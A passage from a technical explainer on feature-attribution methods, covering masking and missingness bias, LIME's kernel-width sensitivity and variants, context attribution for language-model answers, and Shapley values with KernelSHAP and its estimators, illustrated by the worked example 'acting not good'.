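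Fixed references can also produce strange inputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), an image model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. The errors are consistently biased towards "healthy", even when the patches avoid the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely to be. An explanation based on these outputs would treat irrelevant tissue as evidence of a tumour.

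The researchers measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. This measure is imperfect because random masking sometimes hides the tumour itself, which makes "healthy" a reasonable prediction. To reduce the bias, they leave the model unchanged and add a small linear correction to its class scores. They fit the correction so that the result for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete one, preferably with a separate correction for each proportion of missing parts. Across medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the model on masked inputs.

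The correction requires little computation, but the explanation then describes the corrected model. The correction also needs the class scores, which some commercial systems do not provide. Changing the replacement gave inconsistent results, though Sridhar and colleagues tested only simple replacements: average pixel values, shortened text and column averages. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, is designed to accept missing values, but it became more biased on two of the datasets when it used its own treatment of them.

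### Colours and blurs in images

Sokol and Flach tested a photograph of a husky, which a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They covered every region except one. The probability fell to 77% when they filled each covered region with its average colour, and to 9% when they filled the regions with black. An additive explanation of the same prediction would thus divide 6 percentage points among the covered regions in the first case and 74 in the second.

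They then tested eight ways of colouring the regions on 100 photographs, each divided into between 5 and 40 regions. Average colours changed the network's output least, and the gap between them and the other colourings widened as the regions became smaller. The other seven (black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours) had similar effects. Sokol and Flach conclude that analysts should avoid average colours. The solid colours had similar effects when averaged over many pictures, but any one colour can still resemble evidence for a particular class. White patches might suggest snow, and black is the usual background of a brain scan. Repeating an explanation with two colours is an easy check.

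Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, masked regions with noise, blur or a change in contrast because solid patches of any colour look artificial. They compared the explanation of each clear photograph with that of a distorted copy. Under LIME's usual measure of distance between images, masking regions with the same kind of distortion made the two explanations at least as similar as the standard patches did. The advantage disappeared when they used a measure designed to match human vision. Their test measured stability, not faithfulness. A mild blur also removes very little, so an explanation based on it shows where the prediction depends on sharp detail. A region could matter a great deal to the prediction even if blurring it mildly has little effect.

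### What generative filling gains and costs

A generative model can paint grass where a dog was, or write a plausible word into a gap. The completed input looks natural, so it is more like the data the explained model was trained on. If the generator has learned the data perfectly, its fillings are draws from the conditional distribution, and averaging the explained model's outputs over many of them gives the conditional value function. Covert and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and Nguyen, who added generative filling to LIME and two other methods and saw improvements on many measures.

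The main drawback is that a second model's mistakes and tendencies now affect every *v*(*S*). A reliable average also takes more computation, because a single filling is only one sample. The filling may also restore what the analyst wanted to remove. Suppose a language model completes "acting not ___" with "good" half the time and "bad" the other half, and that "acting not bad" scores +1. The full phrase, "acting not good", scores −2, so the average is −0.5, where deletion gave −1. Removing "good" alone now gives it a contribution of −1.5 instead of −1.

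If the generator wrote "good" every time, the word's contribution would be zero, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. Zero would correctly measure the information "good" adds, since the other words already predict it, but would be misleading about whether the classifier uses the word. The tax example has the same problem, with matching records instead of a generator.

### Removing words from a language model's input

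*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out that deleting a word from a text also shifts the positions of the later tokens and requires the analyst to split the text into tokens again. Its method leaves the text intact and prevents the model from attending to the chosen token, that is, from drawing on it when processing other positions. This requires access to the model's internals.

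Another option is to replace the component with a mask token, a special symbol that marks a gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" this way and describes the result as free of unfamiliar signals. That is doubtful for a model that never saw such a symbol during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger justification for its own model, which learned by predicting masked tokens at every position, so the symbol means that nothing is known about the position. Most language models learn to predict the next token instead and have no comparable training with gaps.

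Current methods differ in what they substitute for a removed component. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which explains the answers of reasoning models, replaces an absent token with the internal representation of the end-of-sequence token. The model has been trained on this token, but as a marker that the text has ended. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, blurs image regions and replaces words in the question with padding, the filler used to make texts the same length. Both papers keep the model's response fixed and measure how the change in the input affects the probability of those same words.

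The choice of removal method can reverse a comparison between explanation methods. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting text with filling the gap from retrieved text, and scores explanations by a win rate. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations of the Llama 3.2 model scored 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with retrieved text, while gradient-based explanations improved. On long film reviews, retrieved text gave the higher score for the same model, 91.8% against 71.3%, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves fragments, whereas filling the gaps preserves its length and natural wording. Deletion is still reasonable for short texts such as "acting not good", and the calculations that follow use the eight scores in the table, which are based on deletion.

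## Fitting a simple model around one prediction: LIME

No additive formula reproduces all eight scores for "acting not good", so LIME uses the one that comes closest. Which formula is closest depends on how much weight each masked input has in the fit. For this phrase, the weighting determines whether "good" appears to raise or lower the score.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues set out the following procedure for one input:

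1. Draw *N* masks at random.
2. Build the input for each mask *z* under the removal rule, query the model and record the output *v*(*z*).
3. Give each mask the weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²). Here *D* is the distance between the mask and the original input, whose mask is all ones, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly as more components disappear.
4. Choose *K* components with the Lasso, a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute attributions. Under a heavy penalty every attribution is zero. As the penalty shrinks, components enter the formula one after another, and the first *K* to enter stay.
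5. Refit the formula *g* with only those *K* components and no penalty, so as to minimise the weighted squared loss:

L = Σ π(z)·(v(z) − g(z))²

The coefficients from step 5 are the explanation. The procedure is a practical way of solving a more general problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues write as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

*G* is a family of models simple enough to read, *f* is the model to be explained, and Ω(*g*) measures the complexity of the surrogate *g*, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear formula. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues rule out formulas with more than *K* components by setting Ω to infinity for them. An exact search for the best ten of 100 components would compare about 17 trillion sets, and the Lasso avoids that search.

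On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 masks. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network.

Unlike this outline, the public software fits the final formula by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squared attributions. It also draws masks differently for each kind of data. For text, it picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. For images, it keeps each region independently with probability one half. For tables, it draws each column's range at random, so with the default four ranges a column keeps its original range only a quarter of the time.

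### How the kernel width changes the answer

Three words allow only eight masks, so there is no need to sample. Suppose the analyst uses each mask once, keeps all three words and applies no penalty. If *D* is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of ones and zeros, then *D*² is the number of removed words *k*, and the weight is exp(−*k*/σ²). With σ = 1, the full phrase has weight 1, a text with one word missing 0.37, a text with two missing 0.14 and the empty text 0.05. Different widths give these results:

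| Kernel width σ | not | good | acting | Constant φ₀ | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −5.39 | +0.34 | +0.73 | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −6.13 | −0.28 | +0.86 | 3.66 | 0.89 |
| Approaching 0 | −7 | −1 | +1 | 5 | approaching 1 |

In the top row, where all masks count equally, a word's attribution is the average score of the four texts that contain it minus the average score of the four that do not. For "good", these averages are (4 + 5 − 3 − 2)/4 = 1 and (0 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5, so its attribution is 1.5.

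A narrower kernel changes the averages by giving more weight to texts that keep most of their words. This is equivalent to assuming that each of the other words is present with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 0.5 for a very wide kernel, 0.73 for σ = 1 and 0.86 for σ = 0.75. Adding "good" raises the score of the empty text by 4 and that of "acting" by 5, but lowers that of "not" by 2 and that of "acting not" by 1. Averaging these four effects, weighted by the probability of each text, gives an attribution of 4 − 5*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 0.8, or a σ of about 0.85. For narrower kernels the attribution is negative, because "good" lowers the score of texts that contain "not" and these texts get most of the weight.

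In the limit, the attributions become −7, −1 and +1, exactly the results of removing one word at a time from the full phrase. LIME therefore reduces to a familiar and unsatisfactory method at one extreme of its locality setting.

The higher R² at σ = 0.75 is not a reason to prefer that setting, because changing σ also changes what R² measures. At σ = 0.75, the full phrase and the three texts with one word missing carry 94% of the weight. The formula has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit these four rows almost perfectly whatever the model does. But it fits worse elsewhere, predicting 3.66 for the empty text, whose true score is 0. If all eight rows count equally, the formula fitted at σ = 0.75 reproduces only 33% of the variation, compared with 67% for the formula from the wide kernel.

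The attributions for σ = 0.75 describe how the words act in texts very close to the phrase, while those for the wide kernel describe their average effect when any of the other words may be missing. Both are right for their own set of texts, and R² doesn't show which set matters to the reader. Neither formula reproduces the model's prediction of −2 for the full phrase. The wide kernel gives −0.75 and σ = 0.75 gives −1.90.

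The effect of the choice of kernel width is easier to see when the number of components is limited. With *K* = 2, the explanation keeps "not" and "good" if the kernel is wide. When σ is below about 1.2, "acting" has a larger attribution than "good", so the explanation omits the only word of praise in the phrase. KernelSHAP uses the same regression, but with weights chosen so that the fitted attributions are the Shapley values.

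### What theory shows

Four papers work out what LIME produces when the number of masks is large. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, started with a simplified version for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analysed the default software. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, extended the analysis to other data. In each setting they prove that the attributions settle around fixed values, and they give formulas for those values. For images and a very wide kernel, the formula is:

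φⱼ = 2·(E[f | region j visible] − E[f])

The running example follows the same rule. The average score is 1 over the texts containing "good" and 0.25 over all eight texts, and twice the difference is 1.5.

According to the formulas, LIME gives reasonable explanations of simple models. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations, which helps with random forests because a forest averages many trees. If a table model ignores a column, the column's attribution is zero apart from sampling noise. For a linear image model, a region's attribution is the sum over its pixels of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, whatever the kernel width. For a linear text model, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's attribution is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its value in the document. They also tried a small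 decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large attributions to those three words and nearly zero to the rest. The largest was for "food", the word at the root of the tree.

LIME's attributions are harder to interpret when regions interact, even if the model is simple. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. When the shape lies inside one region, that region receives an attribution of 1 and all others receive 0. When the shape crosses *m* regions and the kernel is wide, each of them receives about 1/2^(*m*−1). Two regions therefore get about a half each, so even a sliver of the shape in a neighbouring region halves the main region's attribution. Five regions get about a sixteenth each, which adds up to less than a third of the output,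 so the sum of LIME's attributions doesn't show how much of a prediction it has explained.

Other results depend on settings that most users never look at. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model of ten columns whose values were spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four ranges per column, the attributions were clearly different from zero, but with five, nearly all of them vanished. The cause is the same cancellation that hid the effect of age in the three-range risk model. For a linear model, a column's attribution is its coefficient times the mean of the person's own range minus the average of the other ranges' means, with the subtraction done first. For a value of 1, that difference is 3.33 with four ranges. With five, the value falls in the middle range and the difference is zero, whatever the coefficient. Two people who fall in the same range on every column also get the same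 explanation, even if the model gives them different predictions.

The kernel width also has such effects on real models. The software uses exp(−*D*²/2ν²), so its bandwidth ν corresponds to σ/√2. For a random forest and a restaurant review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the attribution of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ with the simplified version for tables, which measures distance between the actual values. At a bandwidth of 1, the attributions were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both columns. At 0.53, the second column's attribution was zero.

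*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also reports that all attributions go to zero as the kernel narrows. In the running example they go to −7, −1 and +1 instead, because the example leaves out the ridge penalty that the software includes. When the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight sits on the original input. The other rows barely affect the loss, so shrinking every attribution reduces the penalty with little increase in the loss. With 1,000 evenly drawn masks, σ = 0.3 and the software's default penalty, the attribution of "not" would be about −0.013 instead of −7. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect for a random forest trained on wine data, where LIME returned only zeros at a kernel width of 0.1.

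Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for tables and are satisfied with the default width, which they give as √(0.75*d*) for *d* columns. At that setting, a row in which every column has changed its range still has about half the weight of the original, so the explanation is barely local. Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied with the default of 0.25 for text but know of no principled way to choose a better one. It is sensible to compute the explanation at two or three widths and tell the reader if a component changes sign. This requires no further queries because the same outputs can be reweighted.

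### Tests against models with known reasons

Besides running experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models that were already readable, so the words each model used were known. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any one review. With 15,000 masks and ten words per explanation, LIME recovered over 90% of the words used, on average, for both kinds of model and both datasets. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

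That result greatly helped LIME's reputation, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It measures which words appear in the explanation, not whether their attributions have the right size or sign. In the running example, all the kernels in the table would score 100% on such a test. The test was also lenient, since the explanation could include ten words and at most ten were relevant.

Gaudel and colleagues repeated the exercise on two tabular datasets in 2022 and found more variation. With the kernel width that gave the highest average R², LIME recovered 88% of the columns used by a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, but only 52% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For decision trees, the figures were 94% and 65%. Since LIME missed nearly half of the logistic regression's columns on COMPAS, it needs checking before anyone applies it to a neural network.

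### Why two runs disagree

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different explanations, even though the model itself is usually deterministic, because each run draws its own masks. The choice of masks matters because the surrogate cannot represent interactions between components. These interactions act like noise, and each set of masks contains a different sample of that noise. If the model were exactly additive in the components, the surrogate would fit every masked input perfectly, and any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same attributions.

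In the running example, suppose an analyst draws 50 random masks and weights them equally. Each attribution then has a standard error of roughly 0.43, so "Acting", whose true value is +0.5, would come out negative in about one run in eight. Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and with 5,000 masks the standard error falls to 0.04.

The theoretical guarantees don't help much in choosing the number of masks. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that a certain number is enough, but it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is about 10^69. The software's defaults, 5,000 masks for text and 1,000 for images, work far better than this bound suggests, but nothing guarantees that they are enough for a particular input.

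Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *GLIME* (2023) shows that they can make it less stable. With 20 components, a typical evenly drawn mask removes ten. At σ = 1 its weight is exp(−10), or 0.00005, and 5,000 masks together weigh only about 2.5. A ridge penalty of 1 then affects the fit noticeably, and the few masks that happen to remove little dominate it. One remedy in *GLIME* builds the weights into the sampling. Here it would keep each component with probability 0.73 and count every mask equally, so 5,000 masks would weigh 5,000. Without a penalty, both methods have the same target, but this one needs far fewer queries to reach it.

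LIME's masked images may lie far from the original even when their weights are not tiny. If each of 100 image regions is removed with probability 1/2, a sample of 1,000 masks will probably include none with fewer than 30 regions removed. No weighting of such a sample can recover the model's behaviour near the original image. *GLIME* notes earlier findings that LIME often approximates a model's global behaviour for this reason.

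### The repairs

In their survey of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues sort the problems into five types:

- Locality: the masked inputs do not represent the neighbourhood of the input.
- Fidelity: the surrogate does not match the model, perhaps because it is too simple.
- Interpretability: users cannot make good sense of the result, or the data needs another form of presentation.
- Stability: the explanation changes between runs or after small changes to the input.
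- Efficiency: the queries and the fit take too long.

The types of problem overlap, and fixing one can make another worse. The survey's main table lists 48 variants, of which 20 address stability and only three address efficiency.

The most direct remedy for instability is to draw more masks until the explanation stops changing. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test based on the central limit theorem to determine how many are needed. This uses queries where they are useful, but resolving a near tie between two components can take many queries, and the reader may not care which comes first.

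BayLIME replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the sampled outputs with prior beliefs about the attributions. The attributions vary less from run to run because the prior is always the same, and this helps most when there are few masks. The prior also pulls the attributions towards the analyst's earlier beliefs. If it comes from another explanation method, that method's errors affect the attributions too.

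Some variants change the neighbourhood instead. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses the real records closest to the input, which removes the random sampling but requires access to the training data. OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that best balances stability and fit, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. Judging from the running example, though, the choice seems to depend partly on which texts matter, which no automatic search can determine.

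Gaudel and colleagues address the failure of narrow kernels. (Their method is also called S-LIME, for "smoothed", but is unrelated to the statistical test.) They let a component be partly present, so an image region can fade a little towards black instead of going fully black. All samples can then lie close to the original without being identical to it. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the attributions approach the gradient (the model's rate of change at the input) instead of collapsing to zero.

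On a time-series task, the surrogate for a deep network had an average R² of 0.73 with smoothed LIME and 0.10 with standard LIME. For an image network, the figures were 0.84 and 0.55. Some of this gain is to be expected, since a smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance. The recall figures are more persuasive. Standard LIME found 88% and 52% of the columns on the two logistic regressions, while smoothed LIME found all of them on both. Smoothed LIME barely improved on standard LIME for decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. It cannot handle text, because a word cannot be partly present.

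The surrogate remains additive even with more masks and better neighbourhoods. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) returns to the husky photograph, in which LIME's two most important regions had attributions of 0.4 and 0.3. Adding the second region to the first raised the probability of "Eskimo dog" by only four percentage points, from 77% to 81%, although the second region's attribution suggests an increase of thirty.

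Their method fits a regression tree instead of a linear formula, and under certain conditions the tree matches the model exactly on the masked inputs. For "acting not good", a tree with six leaves reproduces all eight scores. It checks for "good", then for "not", and checks for "acting" only when "good" is present. One tree can also cover several classes, whereas LIME fits a separate formula for each. However, the tree doesn't give one number per word, and a tree that must match 20 interacting components may be too large to read.

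It is hard to say which variant is best, because Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Those that include another variant usually choose BayLIME or Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME, because their code is available. Until somebody compares the main variants on the same models with the same number of queries, the original algorithm with more masks and several kernel widths remains a reasonable baseline.

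### Which sentences of a prompt produced the answer

The same method works for language models that answer questions from supplied documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats the sentences of the documents as components and keeps the model's original answer fixed. It deletes random sets of sentences and measures the probability of the original answer after each deletion. It then fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso, and the coefficients show which sentences supported the answer. The method can also explain a single statement within a longer answer.

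*ContextCite* fits the log-odds of the answer instead of its probability. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-odds fall from +2.2 to −2.2, so the sentence has an effect of 4.4. For a long answer, the log-odds are nearly the same as the log-probability. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its total probability is about 0.000014, and its log-odds and log-probability are both about −11.2.

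Every set of sentences is equally likely and, with no kernel, has equal weight, as in the top row of the table for "acting not good". An attribution therefore measures a sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues obtained useful attributions from as few as 32 masked contexts, even for documents with more sentences than that. Ordinary regression could not do this, but the Lasso can if only a few components matter, and the researchers found that a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In tests on summaries and question answering, attributions from 32 masked contexts predicted the effect of deletions better than attention weights,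 gradients or the similarity between sentence and answer did.

The method works less well when many sentences each matter a little, because 32 outputs are too few to separate their effects and the Lasso will set most of their weights to zero. It also works less well when sentences matter only in combination. SPEX and ProxySPEX address that case by looking for a small number of interactions.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the effect of removing each part of the context individually. It reuses stored calculations, tests whole paragraphs before sentences, and uses a smaller model in place of the large one. These measures make the calculation more than 300 times as fast as it would be without them, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer.

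The faster method also defines a sentence's contribution differently. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both get zero, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Random deletion gives each sentence half of the effect, because the other is missing half the time. Retrieved web pages often repeat one another, so the faster method could give the real source of an answer a score of zero.

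Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move most of the queries to a training stage. They use deletions on a set of examples to learn how much each attention head indicates about a token's influence. For a new answer, they combine the attention weights accordingly, without further deletions. This is about as accurate as methods that use many deletions, but requires access to the model's internals.

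Deletion can also improve the citations that a model writes itself. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for citing sentences that make its statement less likely when removed and support it when they are the only context left. This raised citation quality on a long-document benchmark by up to 5.3 points in F1, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of needed citations that are present.

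## Dividing the prediction among the components: Shapley values

LIME's attributions for "acting not good" change with the kernel width, and none of its fitted formulas reproduces the model's score of −2. A component's Shapley value is its effect on the score, averaged over every order in which the components can be added to the input. This method has no kernel width to set, and its attributions always add up to the difference between the scores of the full and the empty input.

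### Six orders of arrival

Start from the empty text, which scores 0, and add the words one at a time until the phrase is complete. A word's contribution is the change in the score when it arrives. Three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | not | good | acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, not, good | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| acting, good, not | −7 | +5 | 0 | −2 |
| not, acting, good | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
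| not, good, acting | −1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| good, acting, not | −7 | +4 | +1 | −2 |
| good, not, acting | −7 | +4 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

The word "not" lowers the score by 1 when added before "good" and by 7 when added after it. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is −4. The changes in each row take the score from 0 to −2, so they add up to −2, and so do the averages.

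With *M* components there are *M*! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. The usual formula groups them by the set *S* of components that arrive before component *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For "good", this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for "acting", 1/6 for "not" and 1/3 for both. The Shapley value of "good" is therefore 4/3 + 5/6 − 2/6 − 1/3 = 1.5, as in the table.

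### Four axioms with one solution

Other ways of averaging are possible, and the usual argument for this one is that no other satisfies four axioms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call them efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Applied to a prediction, they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to *v*(all components) − *v*(none). This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
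- Symmetry: two components get equal attributions if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect. In the "1 OR 1" example, knowing both values raised the chance of a 1 by a quarter, and each value now gets an eighth.
- Dummy: a component gets zero if adding it never changes the output, whatever else is present.
- Linearity (or additivity): if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. An analyst can therefore explain a random forest by explaining each tree and averaging the results.

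The reason only one solution exists also shows how the Shapley value treats interactions. Any table of scores is a sum of joint terms, one for each group of components, and each term counts only when its whole group is present. For "acting not good", the terms are −1 for "not", +4 for "good", +1 for "acting" with "good", and −6 for "not" with "good", and the rest are zero.

"Acting" has no effect on the −6 term, so its share of that term is zero. "Not" and "good" are interchangeable in it, so they get equal shares, which must be −3 each by efficiency. The same reasoning splits the +1 equally between "acting" and "good". By linearity, we can add up each component's shares, which gives −1 − 3 = −4 for "not", 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "acting". These shares are the only ones that satisfy the axioms. In general, a joint term of size α for a group of *k* components gives α/*k* to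 each member.

The eight scores reflect only which words are present, so they don't show which of the two words acts on the other. A reader who knows English might still prefer to assign the whole −6 to "not", because "not" reverses "good".

### KernelSHAP: the same numbers from a regression

Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if each mask has the right weight. For a mask with *s* of the *M* components present, the weight is:

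π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ]

Here C(*M*, *s*) is the number of masks with *s* components present. For the empty and the full mask, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the formula must match the outputs for these two masks exactly. Therefore φ₀ must equal *v*(none), and the attributions must add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none). Many programs approximate the infinite weights with very large numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues consider this numerically unstable and solve the constrained problem directly.

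To see why this weight works, compare any two components *i* and *j*. At the best fit, the derivatives of the loss with respect to φᵢ and φⱼ must be equal, since otherwise shifting a little from one attribution to the other would improve the fit without changing their sum. Masks that contain both components cancel out of this equation, and masks that contain neither do not appear in it. What remains is:

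φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ t!·(M − t − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ]

The sum runs over all sets *T* that contain neither *i* nor *j*, and *t* is the size of *T*. Subtracting the Shapley formula for *j* from the one for *i* gives the same expression. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same difference between any two attributions. They also give the same total, because of the second constraint, so every attribution must be the same. Fumagalli and colleagues credit the result to Charnes and colleagues, who proved it in 1988.

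The phrase "acting not good" has three words, so the weight is 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 for masks that keep one word and 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3 for masks that keep two. The six partial masks therefore count equally. The constraints set φ₀ to 0 and the sum of the attributions to −2. "Not" scores −1 alone, so one target for its attribution is −1. The phrase without "not" scores 5, so the other two attributions should add up to 5, which gives "not" a second target of −2 − 5 = −7. Because the weights are equal, the best fit is the midpoint, −4. For "good" the two targets are 4 and −1, with midpoint 1.5, and for "acting" they are 0 and 1, with midpoint 0.5. The three midpoints add up to −2, as the constraint requires, so they need no adjustment.

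These targets are the results of the two simple procedures from the beginning. Adding each word to the empty text gave a total of +3, and removing each word from the full phrase gave a total of −7.

With more components, the weights are far from equal. With 20, a mask with one component present or one missing has a weight of 0.05, while a mask with ten present has a weight of about one millionth. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty masks as much weight as nearly full ones, whereas a narrow LIME kernel gives high weight only to nearly full ones.

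### Why equal weights gave the same answer

LIME with a very wide kernel also gave −4, +1.5 and +0.5, although it weighted all eight masks equally and had no constraints. Its attributions are Banzhaf values, another solution from game theory. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) treats Shapley and Banzhaf values as averages of a component's effects, with only the weights differing between the two. For "good", the Banzhaf value gives each of the four effects a weight of 1/4, while the Shapley value uses weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

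The two methods give the same result here because they divide pair terms the same way and the phrase has no three-way term. Under equal weighting, a component's partner in a pair is present in half of the sets, so each member gets half of the pair's term, as it does under the Shapley value. In a group of three, both partners are present in only a quarter of the sets, so equal weighting gives each member a quarter of the group's term, while the Shapley value gives each a third.

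Suppose instead that the full phrase scored −5 and the other seven scores stayed the same. The table would then contain a three-way term of −3. The Shapley values would each fall by 1, to −5, +0.5 and −0.5, and add up to −5. The equally weighted attributions would each fall by 0.75, to −4.75, +0.75 and −0.25, and add up to −4.25. The difference grows with the number of components that interact. If a detector responds only when all five image regions that a shape crosses are visible, wide-kernel LIME gives each region about a sixteenth of the output, while the Shapley value gives each a fifth.

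### Estimating the values from fewer queries

An exact calculation needs all 2^*M* outputs. At a tenth of a second per query, 20 components take 29 hours and 30 components take more than three years. The structure of some models permits a shortcut, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, but for other models the analyst has to estimate the Shapley values.

Permutation sampling draws random orders of arrival and averages the change each component makes to the prediction. In the running example, a single order gives "not" either −1 or −7, so the standard error after *n* orders is 3/√*n*. This is 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.15 after 400.

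Witter and colleagues explain why sampling methods differ in accuracy. One method estimates a component's value from pairs of queries with and without that component. Its error depends on the difference between the two outputs in each pair, which is usually small, but each pair helps estimate only one component's value. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) uses every output to estimate all the components' values, but its error depends on the size of the outputs, which is usually much larger than those differences. KernelSHAP also reuses every output, and its accuracy depends on how closely a linear formula fits the outputs.

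A simple improvement is to query every sampled mask together with its opposite, in which present and absent components trade places. *PolySHAP* (2026) names this paired sampling as the most effective refinement of KernelSHAP's sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why it works, and the running example illustrates the explanation:

| Mask (score) | Opposite mask (score) | Half the difference |
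|---|---|---|
| none (0) | acting, not, good (−2) | 1 |
| acting (0) | not, good (−3) | 1.5 |
| not (−1) | acting, good (5) | −3 |
| good (4) | acting, not (−1) | 2.5 |

Compared with the top row, "acting" adds 0.5, "not" adds −4 and "good" adds 1.5, which are the Shapley values. Taking half the difference removes whatever a mask and its opposite have in common. That common part doesn't affect the Shapley values, because any change a component makes to it in one set cancels an opposite change, with equal weight, in another. The result is exact here because the phrase has no interaction among more than two words. With larger interactions, pairing usually helps but is no longer exact.

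The best recent estimators also replace the linear formula with a more flexible one. Witter and colleagues' method, Tree MSR, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the part of the output that the trees don't capture, and adds the two sets of values, which is valid because Shapley values are linear. If the trees fit well, little remains to estimate by sampling. In tests on eight datasets with 40 queries per component, Tree MSR's mean squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that samples masks more efficiently. On the datasets with 30 or more columns, the explained model was itself a random forest, which suits a method based on trees. But Tree MSR also had the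 lowest error on three of the four smaller datasets, where the model was a neural network. With very few queries, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses only the half-differences. It fits trees to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression that includes them. The researchers compared it with other methods on eight models, with about 100 queries per component. The table shows squared errors for four of the models as multiples of OddSHAP's:

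| Estimator | Film reviews (14 tokens) | Photographs (16 patches) | Cancer data (30 columns) | Crime data (101 columns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 13 | 9 | 26 | 21 |
| LeverageSHAP | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Tree-based MSR | 0.7 | 0.8 | 71 | 4.3 |
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

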